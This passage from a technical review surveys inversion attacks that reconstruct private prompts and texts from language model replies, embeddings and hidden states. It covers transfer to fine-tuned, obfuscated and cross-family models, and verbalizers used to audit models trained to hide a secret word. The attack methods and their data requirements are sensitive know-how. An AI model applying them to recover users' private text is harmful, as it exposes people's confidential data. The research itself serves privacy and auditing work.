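It is unclear whether an attacker needs the target model's weights. Ye and colleagues assume access to them and describe the transfer test as inserting the trained encoder into each new model. But the encoder produces vectors sized for Llama-2 7B, and Llama-2 13B accepts a different size. More likely, only the model that wrote the replies changed, while Llama-2 7B continued to write the prompts. In that case, the attacker needs a freely available model and a single reply from the target.

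### PTP: from Qwen to GPT-4o

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), short for previous-token prediction, treats inversion as writing backwards. Its inverter has the same architecture as Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, but starts from random weights. For each of about 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the target model writes a continuation of up to 256 tokens, and the inverter learns to predict these sequences in reverse order. It then trains on 400 real prompts with the target's replies. To invert a reply, it reads the reply backwards and keeps predicting earlier tokens until it has written the prompt.

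For prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat, Suhail and colleagues report an exact match of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6. Under the usual definitions, the average F1 cannot be lower than the exact match rate, because every exact match has an F1 of 100. Their version of output2prompt has a token F1 of 21 but a Rouge-L of 70, which is equally inconsistent. Their exact match and token F1 may both count how many tokens match position by position, in which case one extra word at the start could ruin the score of an otherwise perfect reconstruction. The 64.8 is therefore not comparable with the exact recovery rates of other inverters. By Rouge-L and cosine similarity, output2prompt did slightly better than PTP in the same test.

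To test transfer, Suhail and colleagues applied the Qwen-trained inverter to GPT-4o's replies to 100 test prompts. The test measures PTP's transfer instead of only illustrating it, but provides little information about exact recovery. They report that token-level recovery became substantially worse, and they base their case for transfer on similarity of meaning. The reconstructed prompts had an average BERT F1 of 82.3 out of 100, a score that compares words by their vectors. That is higher than the 80.7 on Qwen's own replies, which would be a surprising effect of changing models. The reported uncertainty also shrank from 2.7 to 0.06 with the same number of prompts, so the two scores may have been calculated differently.

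The published example is not encouraging. The prompt was "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", and GPT-4o's reply warned against asking competitors directly and suggested market research. From that reply, PTP reconstructed a request for trends in "their pricing strategies" and for ways to increase market share. It could have copied "pricing strategies" from the first sentence of the reply, and its reconstruction missed what the user was asking. One of PTP's seven guesses from Qwen's reply to the same prompt matched the prompt exactly, but that reply began by repeating most of the question.

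An attacker who can query the target could submit each guessed prompt and compare the new reply with the original. Suhail and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and the new replies had an average BERT F1 of 84.5 against the originals. But this check is much weaker than comparing embeddings or hidden states, because different prompts can produce similar replies, and replies can vary even when the prompt is the same.

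## Reusing a hidden-state inverter on other layers and fine-tuned copies

Inverters that take probabilities or replies as input rely on the tokens and words that models share. Hidden states have no such shared vocabulary, and converting them between different models is hard. Transfer should be easier between layers of one model, or from a model to its fine-tuned copy, because the new vectors have nearly the same coordinates as those the inverter was trained on. For example, an attacker may have an inverter for layer 16 but intercept states from layer 20, or have an inverter for a public model but intercept states from a copy that a company has trained further for its own purposes.

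### Why the coordinates carry over

Each layer of a language model computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If u₁₇ is the update from layer 17, and so on, then

h₂₀ = h₁₆ + u₁₇ + u₁₈ + u₁₉ + u₂₀

The state at layer 20 is the state at layer 16 plus four updates. Suppose each update is perpendicular to everything before it and a fifth as long as the state it is added to. The state then turns by 11 degrees over one layer, 22 over four and 43 over 16. An inverter might work well one layer from where it was trained and much less well 16 layers away. Real updates are less regular, and some point against earlier content and partly erase it.

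Fine-tuning changes the updates, but often only slightly. A popular method, LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are long, thin matrices, so the correction can act in only a few directions. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "not-too-far" for the general pattern that fine-tuning leaves the features an inverter uses largely unchanged. Even a small change is a problem for SipIt's exact matching, but a trained inverter may tolerate it.

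### Moving to another layer

Chen, Qin and colleagues tested an inverter on layers other than the one it was trained on. They studied split learning, in which a client runs the first and last few layers of a model and a server runs the rest, so the server receives hidden states but no text. In their example with Llama-2 7B Chat, the client has the first two and last two of the 32 layers. The inverter worked across layers and did better on nearby ones, as one would expect given the residual stream.

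More evidence comes from verbalizers, language models trained to describe a hidden state or answer questions about it. LatentQA trained a model to use hidden states to answer questions about a system prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) built on this work by adding more kinds of question and states from several layers. Each of its oracles reads one model's states, whereas the Universal Activation Verbalizer reads those of several.

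The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each hidden state and a question. The software adds the hidden state v to the placeholder's own vector h, after rescaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Rescaling removes one difference between layers, the length of their vectors. In one training task, which is close to inversion, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the given states.

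The oracles were trained on states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. They also worked at 33% and 66%, but did poorly at 0% and 10%. The poor results may reflect a lack of information in the early states rather than a failure of transfer. Before the first layer, a state contains only its own token, so an oracle cannot use it to answer questions about the surrounding text.

A decoder can even do better on an unfamiliar layer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this with a natural language autoencoder, a type of verbalizer that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the target model:

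1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of a word's vector and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ.

The two train together to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², so they need no labels for what the states mean. The standard version reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

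Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on 20 "Taboo" models, copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, the autoencoder revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. In another test, they added a vector for a concept, such as a particular object, to the states at layer 12. The autoencoder then named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. Later layers may have obscured the information, so that reading it earlier helped more than using an unfamiliar layer hurt.

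They also trained a version that reads layers 8 to 35 together but reconstructs only layer 24. It was more sensitive to information in early layers and did about as well as the original, or better, on their other tests. It requires the states from all 28 layers, so it suits an auditor who has the weights better than an attacker who intercepts a single layer.

An attacker could also convert the states and leave the decoder unchanged. The tuned lens, a method from 2023, fits a linear map plus a shift for each layer, so that the model's own output layer can turn that layer's states into next-token predictions. A similar map could be fitted from layer 20 to layer 16, and an attacker with the model's weights could generate unlimited pairs of states to fit it. But a map that preserves the next-token prediction may still lose details of the earlier text that an inverter needs.

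### From a public model to its derivatives

In split learning, the server often knows the public model that the client started from but not the client's current weights. Chen, Qin and colleagues call this semi-white-box access. Their attack trains an inverter on the public model's states and applies it to the states from the client's fine-tuned layers. It then refines the reconstruction by optimisation, using those states and the gradients that pass through the server during fine-tuning.

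*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* reports how much worse an attack performs when it uses the public model in place of a model derived from it. The attack searches for input vectors that produce the observed states in the attacker's model, then replaces each vector with the nearest token, without training an inverter. The attacker had Llama-3 8B Instruct. One target was a medical fine-tune of that model, and the other was Llama-3.1 8B, which the study treats as a further-trained version. All the states came from the middle layer.

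The attacker either used Llama-3 as it was or first trained it to imitate the target. Imitation training minimises the distance between the two models' hidden states for the same texts, so it requires querying the target. The table gives token F1 out of 100.

| Target | Prompts | Llama-3 unchanged | Llama-3 after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tune | Mental health | 32.1 | 43.4 |
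| Medical fine-tune | Coding | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | Mental health | 27.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | Coding | 15.6 | 16.7 |

When the target was Llama-3 itself, so that the attacker had the exact weights, the same attack scored about 91 on mental-health prompts and 76 on coding prompts. Small differences in weights therefore removed most of the accuracy. The attack is fragile because it chooses the token nearest to each recovered vector. Even with the exact weights, it replaced "friend" with "boyfriend" because the recovered vector was slightly closer to the wrong word, and different weights shift the vectors further. Imitation training restored only part of the lost accuracy, and almost none of it for Llama-3.1 on coding prompts.

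A trained inverter did much better than the search-based attack. The attacker trained T5-base on Llama-3.1's states for about 9,500 general prompts, then applied it unchanged to Llama-3's states. The best version had an F1 of 79 on mental-health prompts and 41 on coding prompts, close to its results without transfer. The search-based attack had scored 28 and 16 between the same two models in the opposite direction, with Llama-3 unchanged. The two attacks may not have used the same prompts, but the gap is large. A trained inverter has learned which words usually go together, so a slightly displaced state can still lead it to the right sentence. The search inserts stray tokens, sometimes from other languages, while the inverter writes clean text but may leave out whole sentences.

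The attacker has to know which public model the target comes from. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* solves this by training a small network for each public model to compress and restore that model's hidden states. Each network restores the states of its model's derivatives well but those of unrelated models badly. In tests on 201 derivatives of Llama-3 and 13 unrelated models, this difference mostly separated the two groups, and a combination of three networks identified derivatives of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly. For this step, the attacker sends its own texts to the target, but an attacker who already knows the target's origin can train an inverter on the public model without querying the target or using leaked pairs.

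### Natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Auditors usually have the fine-tuned model's weights but want to avoid training a new decoder for every copy. Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders, called oracles, only on hidden states from the original models, then applied them to fine-tuned copies. For Taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B, the oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states.

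In autumn 2026, two overlapping teams tested whether natural language autoencoders also work unchanged on fine-tuned copies. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the autoencoders reconstruct the copies' states. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error)/σ²

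Here σ² measures how much the original model's states vary between neutral prompts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is about what an autoencoder would get on those prompts by always returning the average state. The shift from fine-tuning is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' states for the same text, divided by σ², so a shift of 1 is as large as the typical variation between neutral prompts.

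The main test used 20 Taboo copies of each of four models. The neutral prompts were sentences about everyday things such as trains and gardens, and the other prompts were demands for the secret word. Shifts are medians, and changes in FVE are averages.

| Original model | Shift, neutral | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
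| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Fine-tuning changes the hidden states far more on prompts related to the purpose of the fine-tuning. An attack that works on ordinary text may therefore do worse on the material a company fine-tuned its model to handle.

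Scores fell most for Llama-3.3-70B, and the drop was significant for all 20 of its fine-tuned copies on both kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning moved its hidden states furthest, and its autoencoder also lost more accuracy for the same amount of movement. Its scores started higher than the other models', so even after the drop they were comparable to those for the original Qwen model. The test included only one model of this size, with one autoencoder, so it cannot show whether large models are generally worse for transfer.

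The improvement for Qwen is odd because the autoencoder never trained on the copies. It may occur because σ² always comes from the original model. If fine-tuning made the states more alike, they would be easier to reconstruct, and the score would rise even if the descriptions were no better.

For other copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on reconstruction depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Light training to make the model sound more human caused no significant change. Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code, differed so much that the autoencoder became unusable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the shift before reusing an autoencoder, which is easy for anyone who can run both models.

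Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can allow good reconstruction while misrepresenting what the state does, because it only has to contain enough information for the reconstructor to identify the state. Secret words are a better test because the right answer is known.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the verbalizers unchanged to 12 Taboo copies, three for each of the same four models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at between 14% and 27% of token positions, depending on the model and the word, so an auditor who read descriptions from several positions would have a good chance of seeing it.

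Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's state from the copy's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most copies, although "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared in descriptions of copies with other secrets. The method was worse at finding broader changes. On three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, an auditing agent that used the descriptions scored 2.7 out of 5 on average. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.8, and the best existing method scored 3.6.

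### Reading the state or restating the text

A hidden state contains much of the text that led to it, so a verbalizer might just recover and paraphrase that text. This would be enough for an attacker who wants the text, but an auditor would learn nothing that isn't already in the transcript.

The way autoencoders learn makes this a serious objection. Before joint training, the verbalizer learns from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The reconstruction objective may then reward quotation, as one of Bazzani and Mossing's experiments suggests. They trained an autoencoder that reads the states of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below the full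 autoencoder's roughly 0.8.

Torrielli and colleagues used the Taboo models as a control. Each model had three copies, fine-tuned with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three copies the same four prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical for all three copies, the verbalizer named the copy's own secret 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's secret at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only paraphrased the text would have named each word equally often for all three copies.

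The results of Blasi Núñez and colleagues support this conclusion. For three of their four models, the secret was easiest to recover from formatting tokens that come before the user's request. The hidden states at these tokens are the same whatever the user asks, because later tokens cannot affect them. The only instruction before them, if any, is a standard one to be a helpful assistant, which contains no clue to the secret.

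These controls show that verbalizers can read information that fine-tuning added to the states. The many descriptions that never mention the secret could still be paraphrase, and an auditor looking for something unknown would find it harder to tell paraphrase from added information.

### Training on several obfuscated copies

Fine-tuning changes hidden states as a side effect, but a client can also change them deliberately to hide its text from a server. ObfusLM, for example, secretly shuffles the vocabulary and mixes the vectors of similar tokens. An attacker who knows the method but not the secret can build a shadow model, which is a copy obfuscated with their own secret. They can then run any text through the shadow model and train an inverter on the resulting pairs of text and hidden states.

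An inverter trained in this way often fails on the real target. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) gives the example of the word "audience", which an earlier inverter, InvBert, recognised reliably in the shadow model's states but usually misclassified in the target's. For ObfusLM, accuracy on the target even fell as training continued, because the inverter was learning peculiarities of the shadow model.

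DeepInvert trains on several shadow models with different secrets. To see why this helps, suppose that the state for a token x in copy k is roughly

hₖ(x) = s(x) + nₖ(x)

where s(x) reflects the token's meaning and nₖ(x) depends on the secret of copy k. With a single copy, "audience" always comes with the same n₁, so the inverter can use n₁ to recognise the word just as well as s. With several copies, n changes while s stays the same. An inverter that relies on s does well on all of them, and it has a better chance on the target, where n is new but s is familiar. The method can work only if the obfuscation preserves some of s, and a defence has to do that if the server's model is to remain useful.

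Against ObfusLM on film reviews, DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for InvBert. Besides using additional shadow models, DeepInvert trains on the target's own states without knowing their texts. It hides some of the vectors in a sequence and trains the inverter to make the same predictions as it did before they were hidden. The comparison therefore does not show how much the additional shadow models contribute.

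The attacker needs the target's states, knowledge of the model and the defence, and enough computing power to run the shadow models, but no leaked pairs. The reconstructions can still contain serious errors. For a medical question processed by Llama-3 8B, DeepInvert recovered the patient's age, sex and antidepressant but changed "major depressive disorder" to "minor depressive disorder" and got the temperature and pulse wrong.

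The same reasoning may apply to ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker could train an inverter on many of the hundreds of existing public derivatives of Llama-3 and then use it on a private one. The inverter would learn to ignore whatever varies between derivatives.

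## One decoder for the hidden states of several models

An inverter trained on Llama-3 can also work on models derived from it because they all started from the same weights. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models started from different weights, and their hidden states often differ even in length. To read all of them with one decoder, an attacker or auditor has to convert each model's states into vectors that the decoder can use.

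### From a small model into a larger one

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, tried this with pairs of models from the same family. Their method takes the hidden state of a phrase from one run and inserts it into another run, whose prompt invites a description. The prompt lists entries such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with the letter x. If the state of "Diana, Princess of Wales" replaces the state at x, the model should continue with a description of Diana.

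When the second run used a different model, the state was first converted with a linear map plus a shift. States were moved from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to Pythia 12B. With the best combinations of layers, the larger model recovered the most likely next token about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia.

Vicuna 13B also generally described the 7B model's states better than the 7B model did, as measured by similarity to Wikipedia's descriptions. Pythia showed no such gain, because its smaller model was already better at the task. Vicuna's result does not prove that the larger model extracted more from the state, because once it has recognised Diana, it can add facts about her from its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information.

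### How the Universal Activation Verbalizer works

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, replaced the linear map with a larger trained adapter and moved states between model families. In the standard version of their system, UAV, Qwen3-4B reads a single hidden state from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The adapter works in three steps:

1. A linear layer expands the state's 4,096 numbers into eight vectors of 2,560 numbers each, the size of Qwen's token vectors.
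2. The adapter also has 64 query vectors, which it learns during training and which are the same for every input. Each query collects information from the eight vectors, in two rounds.
3. The 64 results, called soft tokens, go into Qwen's prompt where the vectors of ordinary words would go, although they correspond to no words.

Leaving out normalisation and some other details, a query q changes in each round to

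q′ = q + W_o Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp((W_q q) · kⱼ / √d)

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are linear functions of the j-th of the eight vectors, d is the number of coordinates in the dot product, and the weights aⱼ sum to one. A query can take more from some of the eight vectors than from others. The soft tokens contain no more information about the text than the single state they come from, but Qwen can take them as input.

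Training has two stages. In stage 1, Qwen stays fixed and the adapter learns from about 357,000 texts to make Qwen reproduce the text up to the position of the hidden state. The loss is the usual one for inverters, averaged over tokens, so after stage 1 the system is an ordinary inverter.

Stage 2 teaches the decoder to answer questions about the texts. A larger Qwen model generated roughly 950,000 questions and answers, such as "What was this person's profession?" The decoder receives the soft tokens and the question but never the text. The loss has the same form, with the answer in place of the text. Training continues to update the adapter and also updates a LoRA correction to the decoder's weights.

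For a new target model, Zhao and colleagues can repeat both stages or use adapter-only transfer, which keeps the decoder and its LoRA correction fixed and trains a new adapter from scratch. Similarly, ALGEN needs only a new matrix for each new target. But UAV's adapter has about 241 million parameters and needs far more than the 1,000 pairs ALGEN uses.

### Results across Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen

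The test has 1,500 questions about texts of at most 64 tokens. Of these, 700 ask for facts from Wikipedia passages, and the rest ask for a summary or for properties such as topic and tone. The table gives Rouge-L on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target model | Decoder | What training changes | All questions | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and decoder | 0.286 | 0.295 |
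| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and decoder | 0.274 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, tuned on Qwen's states | Adapter only | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and decoder | 0.254 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, tuned on Llama's states | Adapter only | 0.260 | 0.239 |

Replacing Llama's own decoder with Qwen lowers the overall score by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022). The loss is larger on facts, where a small error in the conversion can turn one name into another. On the same questions, two verbalizers that read only their own model's states, LatentQA and an activation oracle, scored 0.285 and 0.273 for Llama. An untrained method that inserts the states into a prompt scored 0.071.

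The apparent advantage of adapter-only transfer over full training in the last two rows is based on an unfair comparison. The Qwen decoder that reads Qwen's own states was trained with an older recipe that used a smaller LoRA correction. The adapter-only test on Llama probably reused that weaker decoder, so a better decoder might bring the test's score closer to 0.274.

Qwen3-4B also read states from Gemma-3-4B (0.266), Gemma-3-12B (0.269) and Yi-1.5-34B (0.299), so large targets are evidently not harder to read. Each of these models got its own adapter and LoRA correction. The results therefore show that one kind of decoder can learn to read several models. Adapter-only transfer is a stricter test of a shared decoder, and it has results only for Llama and Qwen.

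Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence with an earlier inverter, *Rep2Text*. They trained adapters for four target models and left the decoder, Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged. The task was to reconstruct 16 tokens of Wikipedia text from the last token's hidden state. GPT-4.1-mini judged how well the reconstructions preserved names and topics. All scores run from 0 to 1, and each row uses the target's best layer.

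| Target model | Layer | Rouge-L | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The decoder reconstructs text more accurately, word for word, from Gemma's and Mistral's hidden states than from its own. Belonging to the same model family as the target therefore gives no clear advantage once an adapter is in place. The reconstructions still get details wrong. For example, a list of shipwrecks in September 1842 became a list of shipwrecks in January 1840.

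The choice of decoder affects the scores somewhat. With Mistral's states, two Llama decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.50 and 0.51, while Qwen decoders of 14, 32 and 72 billion scored 0.45 to 0.49. In the UAV tests, by contrast, scores rose with the size of the Qwen decoder, from 0.239 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.274 at 4 billion, 0.283 at 8 billion and 0.296 at 14 billion. The UAV paper's text describes the 8-billion decoder as worse than the 4-billion one, but its table shows the opposite on every measure except BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors and is almost equal for the two. A larger decoder may help more with answering questions than with copying text.

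A small decoder also takes less compute to train. For a target with 12 billion parameters, training the model to read its own states took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass through the data in stage 1 and 26.5 in stage 2. The 4-billion Qwen decoder took 2.7 and 11.6, which is 57% less in total. The validation loss rose only from 1.600 to 1.659. UAV trains on stored hidden states, so the target model does not have to stay in memory.

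### Separating the hidden state from the decoder's guesses

A decoder can answer some questions without any hidden state. If the question is which party a US politician belongs to, "Republican" is a good guess. Zhao and colleagues tested how much of UAV's performance comes from such guesses by removing parts of the system:

- The original decoder, with only the question, did poorly, especially on facts.
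- Adding an untrained adapter with random weights did not help.
- An adapter from stage 1, with the original decoder, helped a little.
- The decoder from stage 2, without the adapter's output, did much better than the original decoder on questions about topic and tone. It remained far behind the full system on facts and summaries.

The last control is the most useful, because it shows what the decoder learned about typical answers. A decoder trained on thousands of questions about tweets learns that the answers often mention frustration or humour, so UAV's scores on such questions are weak evidence that it reads the state. Its advantage on facts is much stronger evidence, because the decoder would be unlikely to produce the right name or place without information from the state.

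Training on mismatched pairs is another way to measure how much a decoder guesses. In the *Rep2Text* experiments, an adapter trained on states paired with unrelated texts scored a Rouge-L of 0.076, compared with 0.474 for correct pairs. The lower score is about what ALGEN got from random vectors. Zhao and colleagues also trained an adapter to output each text with its words in reverse order, and it scored 0.410. A decoder that relied mainly on common English word patterns would have scored much lower.

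These controls show that the hidden state affects the answer, but not that every detail comes from it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's world knowledge rather than the target model's. They also got strong results on a common test without using the target's internal states. This criticism matters much less to an attacker who wants only the input text than to an auditor who wants to know what the target represents as true.

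A decoder from another family could make such an audit easier to interpret. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a verbalizer built from the model it reads shares that model's prior knowledge, so the paper's tests cannot separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the model's. If a decoder that does not know a fact reports it from another model's state, the fact probably came from the state. Auditors would first have to check what the decoder knows.

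### How good the answers are

A Rouge-L of 0.27 is hard to interpret for short answers. In one published example, the question is which part of Osaka a place is in. UAV's answer, "the Kita-ku district", is wrong but scores 0.33 because it shares "ku" with the right answer, "Nishinari-ku". In another example, "Catholic church" scores only 0.40 because the reference answer is a longer phrase about a diocese of that church.

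Two language models judged 50 answers of each type against the original texts, on a scale from 0 to 5. For questions about facts, 64% to 70% of the answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24% to 30% scored that high for detail. Summaries did worst, with 8% to 16% scoring at least 3 for topic. This is surprising because the *Rep2Text* reconstructions preserve the topic well. The summaries also have a lower average Rouge-L in this test than in the main results, so they may come from a different version of the system.

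An answer that gets the topic right but the details wrong can be more dangerous than no answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested UAV on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, using Llama to decode its own hidden states. UAV named the patient correctly 8% of the time and invented a name 87% of the time. It got every patient's sex right, though a language model given no information about the patient was right 70% of the time. Its answer for age was within two years of the truth 32% of the time, compared with 20% for that baseline.

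### Reconstructing first and answering later

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces AVPO, a method that tries to reduce such inventions. AVPO's inverter only reconstructs the text, as UAV does after stage 1. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so an auditor can see whether an error arose in the reconstruction or in the answer.

The inverter first learns from known texts in the usual way. It then produces eight reconstructions for each hidden state, and a reward ranks them:

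R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G and D measure how well the question-answering model can recover the gist and a detail from the reconstruction. A is an F1 score for names and numbers. From each set, the method selects a preferred reconstruction r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻, and trains the inverter P on this loss:

L = −log σ(β[log P(r⁺ | h)/P₀(r⁺ | h) − log P(r⁻ | h)/P₀(r⁻ | h)])

P₀ is the inverter before the current round of training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the inverter makes the preferred text more likely, relative to P₀, than the rejected text.

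The table compares AVPO with a rerun of UAV on the same questions. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average of gist and detail recovery as judged by a language model. All texts have at most 64 tokens.

| Target model | Decoder | UAV | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own | 0.492 | 0.458 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.439 | 0.389 | 0.624 |
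| Mistral-Small-24B | Its own | not reported | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.433 | 0.411 | 0.638 |

After four or five rounds of training, the small Qwen decoder reconstructs text from both models' hidden states slightly better than the models themselves do. This is the strongest result so far for a decoder from another model family, but the scores probably overstate the gain. Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards and judged the final answers, so the decoder may have learned to produce text that Qwen3-32B scores highly. For Llama's states, the share of the decoder's reconstructions that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 37%. In a smaller experiment with one round of training, recovery of gist and details improved, but the F1 score for names and numbers, which needs no judge, fell from 0.232 to 0.228.

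A test with a different judge supports part of the gain. On 250 harmful requests, with Llama reading its own states, preference training raised recovery of the user's intent from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for UAV and 0.07 without information. On the clinical summaries, AVPO invented a name only 10% of the time, but it found the right one only 3% of the time, and its accuracy on patients' sex fell to 70%, the same as guessing. The method is better suited to finding what a text is about than to identifying a patient.

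### An adapter trained without questions

UAV's adapters learn from questions and answers in stage 2, but a decoder can also work with an adapter trained without them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that another network has identified as possible concepts. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to explain its own features in words. To read features from the 1-billion and 4-billion Gemma-3 models, they ran the same unlabelled text through each smaller model and the 27-billion one, then fitted a linear map plus a shift between them, much as in *Patchscopes*.

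Let W be the matrix of that map and b the shift. A feature is a direction v that adds to a hidden state h, so its effect after conversion is

(W(h + v) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wv

The shift cancels, and the large model receives Wv. On one of the test sets, its explanations of the 1-billion model's features agreed with reference explanations 18.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a verbalizer trained on that small model. On the 4-billion model's features, the large model did worse than that model's own verbalizer (32.8% against 37.6%). The large model scored 52.3% on its own features, though these were different and perhaps easier to explain.

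The method relies on the models splitting text into the same tokens, so that every hidden state in one has a counterpart in the other. It would need another way to match positions between Llama and Qwen, which tokenize text differently. Explaining a feature is also easier than reconstructing a text, since the explanation is only a few words long.

### Text length, layers and access

All the UAV tests use short texts, and wording quickly becomes harder to recover from a single hidden state as texts get longer. In the *Rep2Text* experiments, when Llama-3.1-8B decoded its own hidden states, Rouge-L fell from 0.59 for 8-token texts to 0.28 for 64-token texts. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.45 for 16 tokens and 0.20 for 256.

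Each UAV adapter reads only one layer of one model. Adapters for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 7.7 billion parameters, almost as many as the model itself. The best layer also depends on the task. Of the layers tested in Qwen3-4B, UAV answered questions best from layer 27, while the exact words of short texts were easiest to recover from Llama around layer 10.

The decoder also needs training on the kind of question it will be asked. A version of UAV trained without fact questions had a BERTScore of 0.143 on them. Adding fact questions to the training raised the score to 0.361. Training on fact questions alone worked about as well but made the decoder worse at the questions it was originally trained on.

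Adapter-only transfer avoids retraining the decoder, but it does not reduce the access an attacker needs. The adapter must still be trained on the target's hidden states for many known texts. An attacker can generate these with the model's weights or by querying a service that returns hidden states, but is unlikely to get that many from a leak. Smaller collections may still be useful. In a *Rep2Text* test with 16-token texts, BERTScore was 0.64 with 10,000 training texts, 0.78 with 320,000 and 0.80 with 640,000, compared with 0.40 for mismatched pairs. No one has reported how UAV's adapter-only transfer performs with a few thousand pairs.

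## Inverters trained on many languages

Nearly all the reconstructions so far were of English texts. Many companies store vectors of texts in other languages, often from a single encoder that covers about a hundred languages. An attacker who can query such an encoder can train an inverter on any language with enough available text. If the attacker does not know which language the stolen texts are in, one inverter trained on several languages might work for all of them.

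### Four European languages

Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024), in *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, used Vec2Text to test single-language inverters and a multilingual inverter on English, French, German and Spanish. The inverters reconstructed text from the embeddings of multilingual-e5-base, an open encoder. The training data came from a collection of news and everyday texts with parallel versions in all four languages. Each single-language inverter was trained on 3 to 5 million sentences, and the multilingual one on 5 million, about 1.2 million per language.

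The table gives BLEU out of 100, then the percentage of 32-token texts recovered exactly, after 50 rounds of correction with eight candidates per round. The figures come from the paper's first version, *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024).

| Language | Single-language inverter | Multilingual inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.0, 65.0% | 77.7, 56.8% |
| French | 74.5, 54.4% | 73.0, 49.6% |
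| German | 69.5, 47.4% | 54.1, 29.6% |
| English | 48.5, 12.0% | 32.0, 7.4% |

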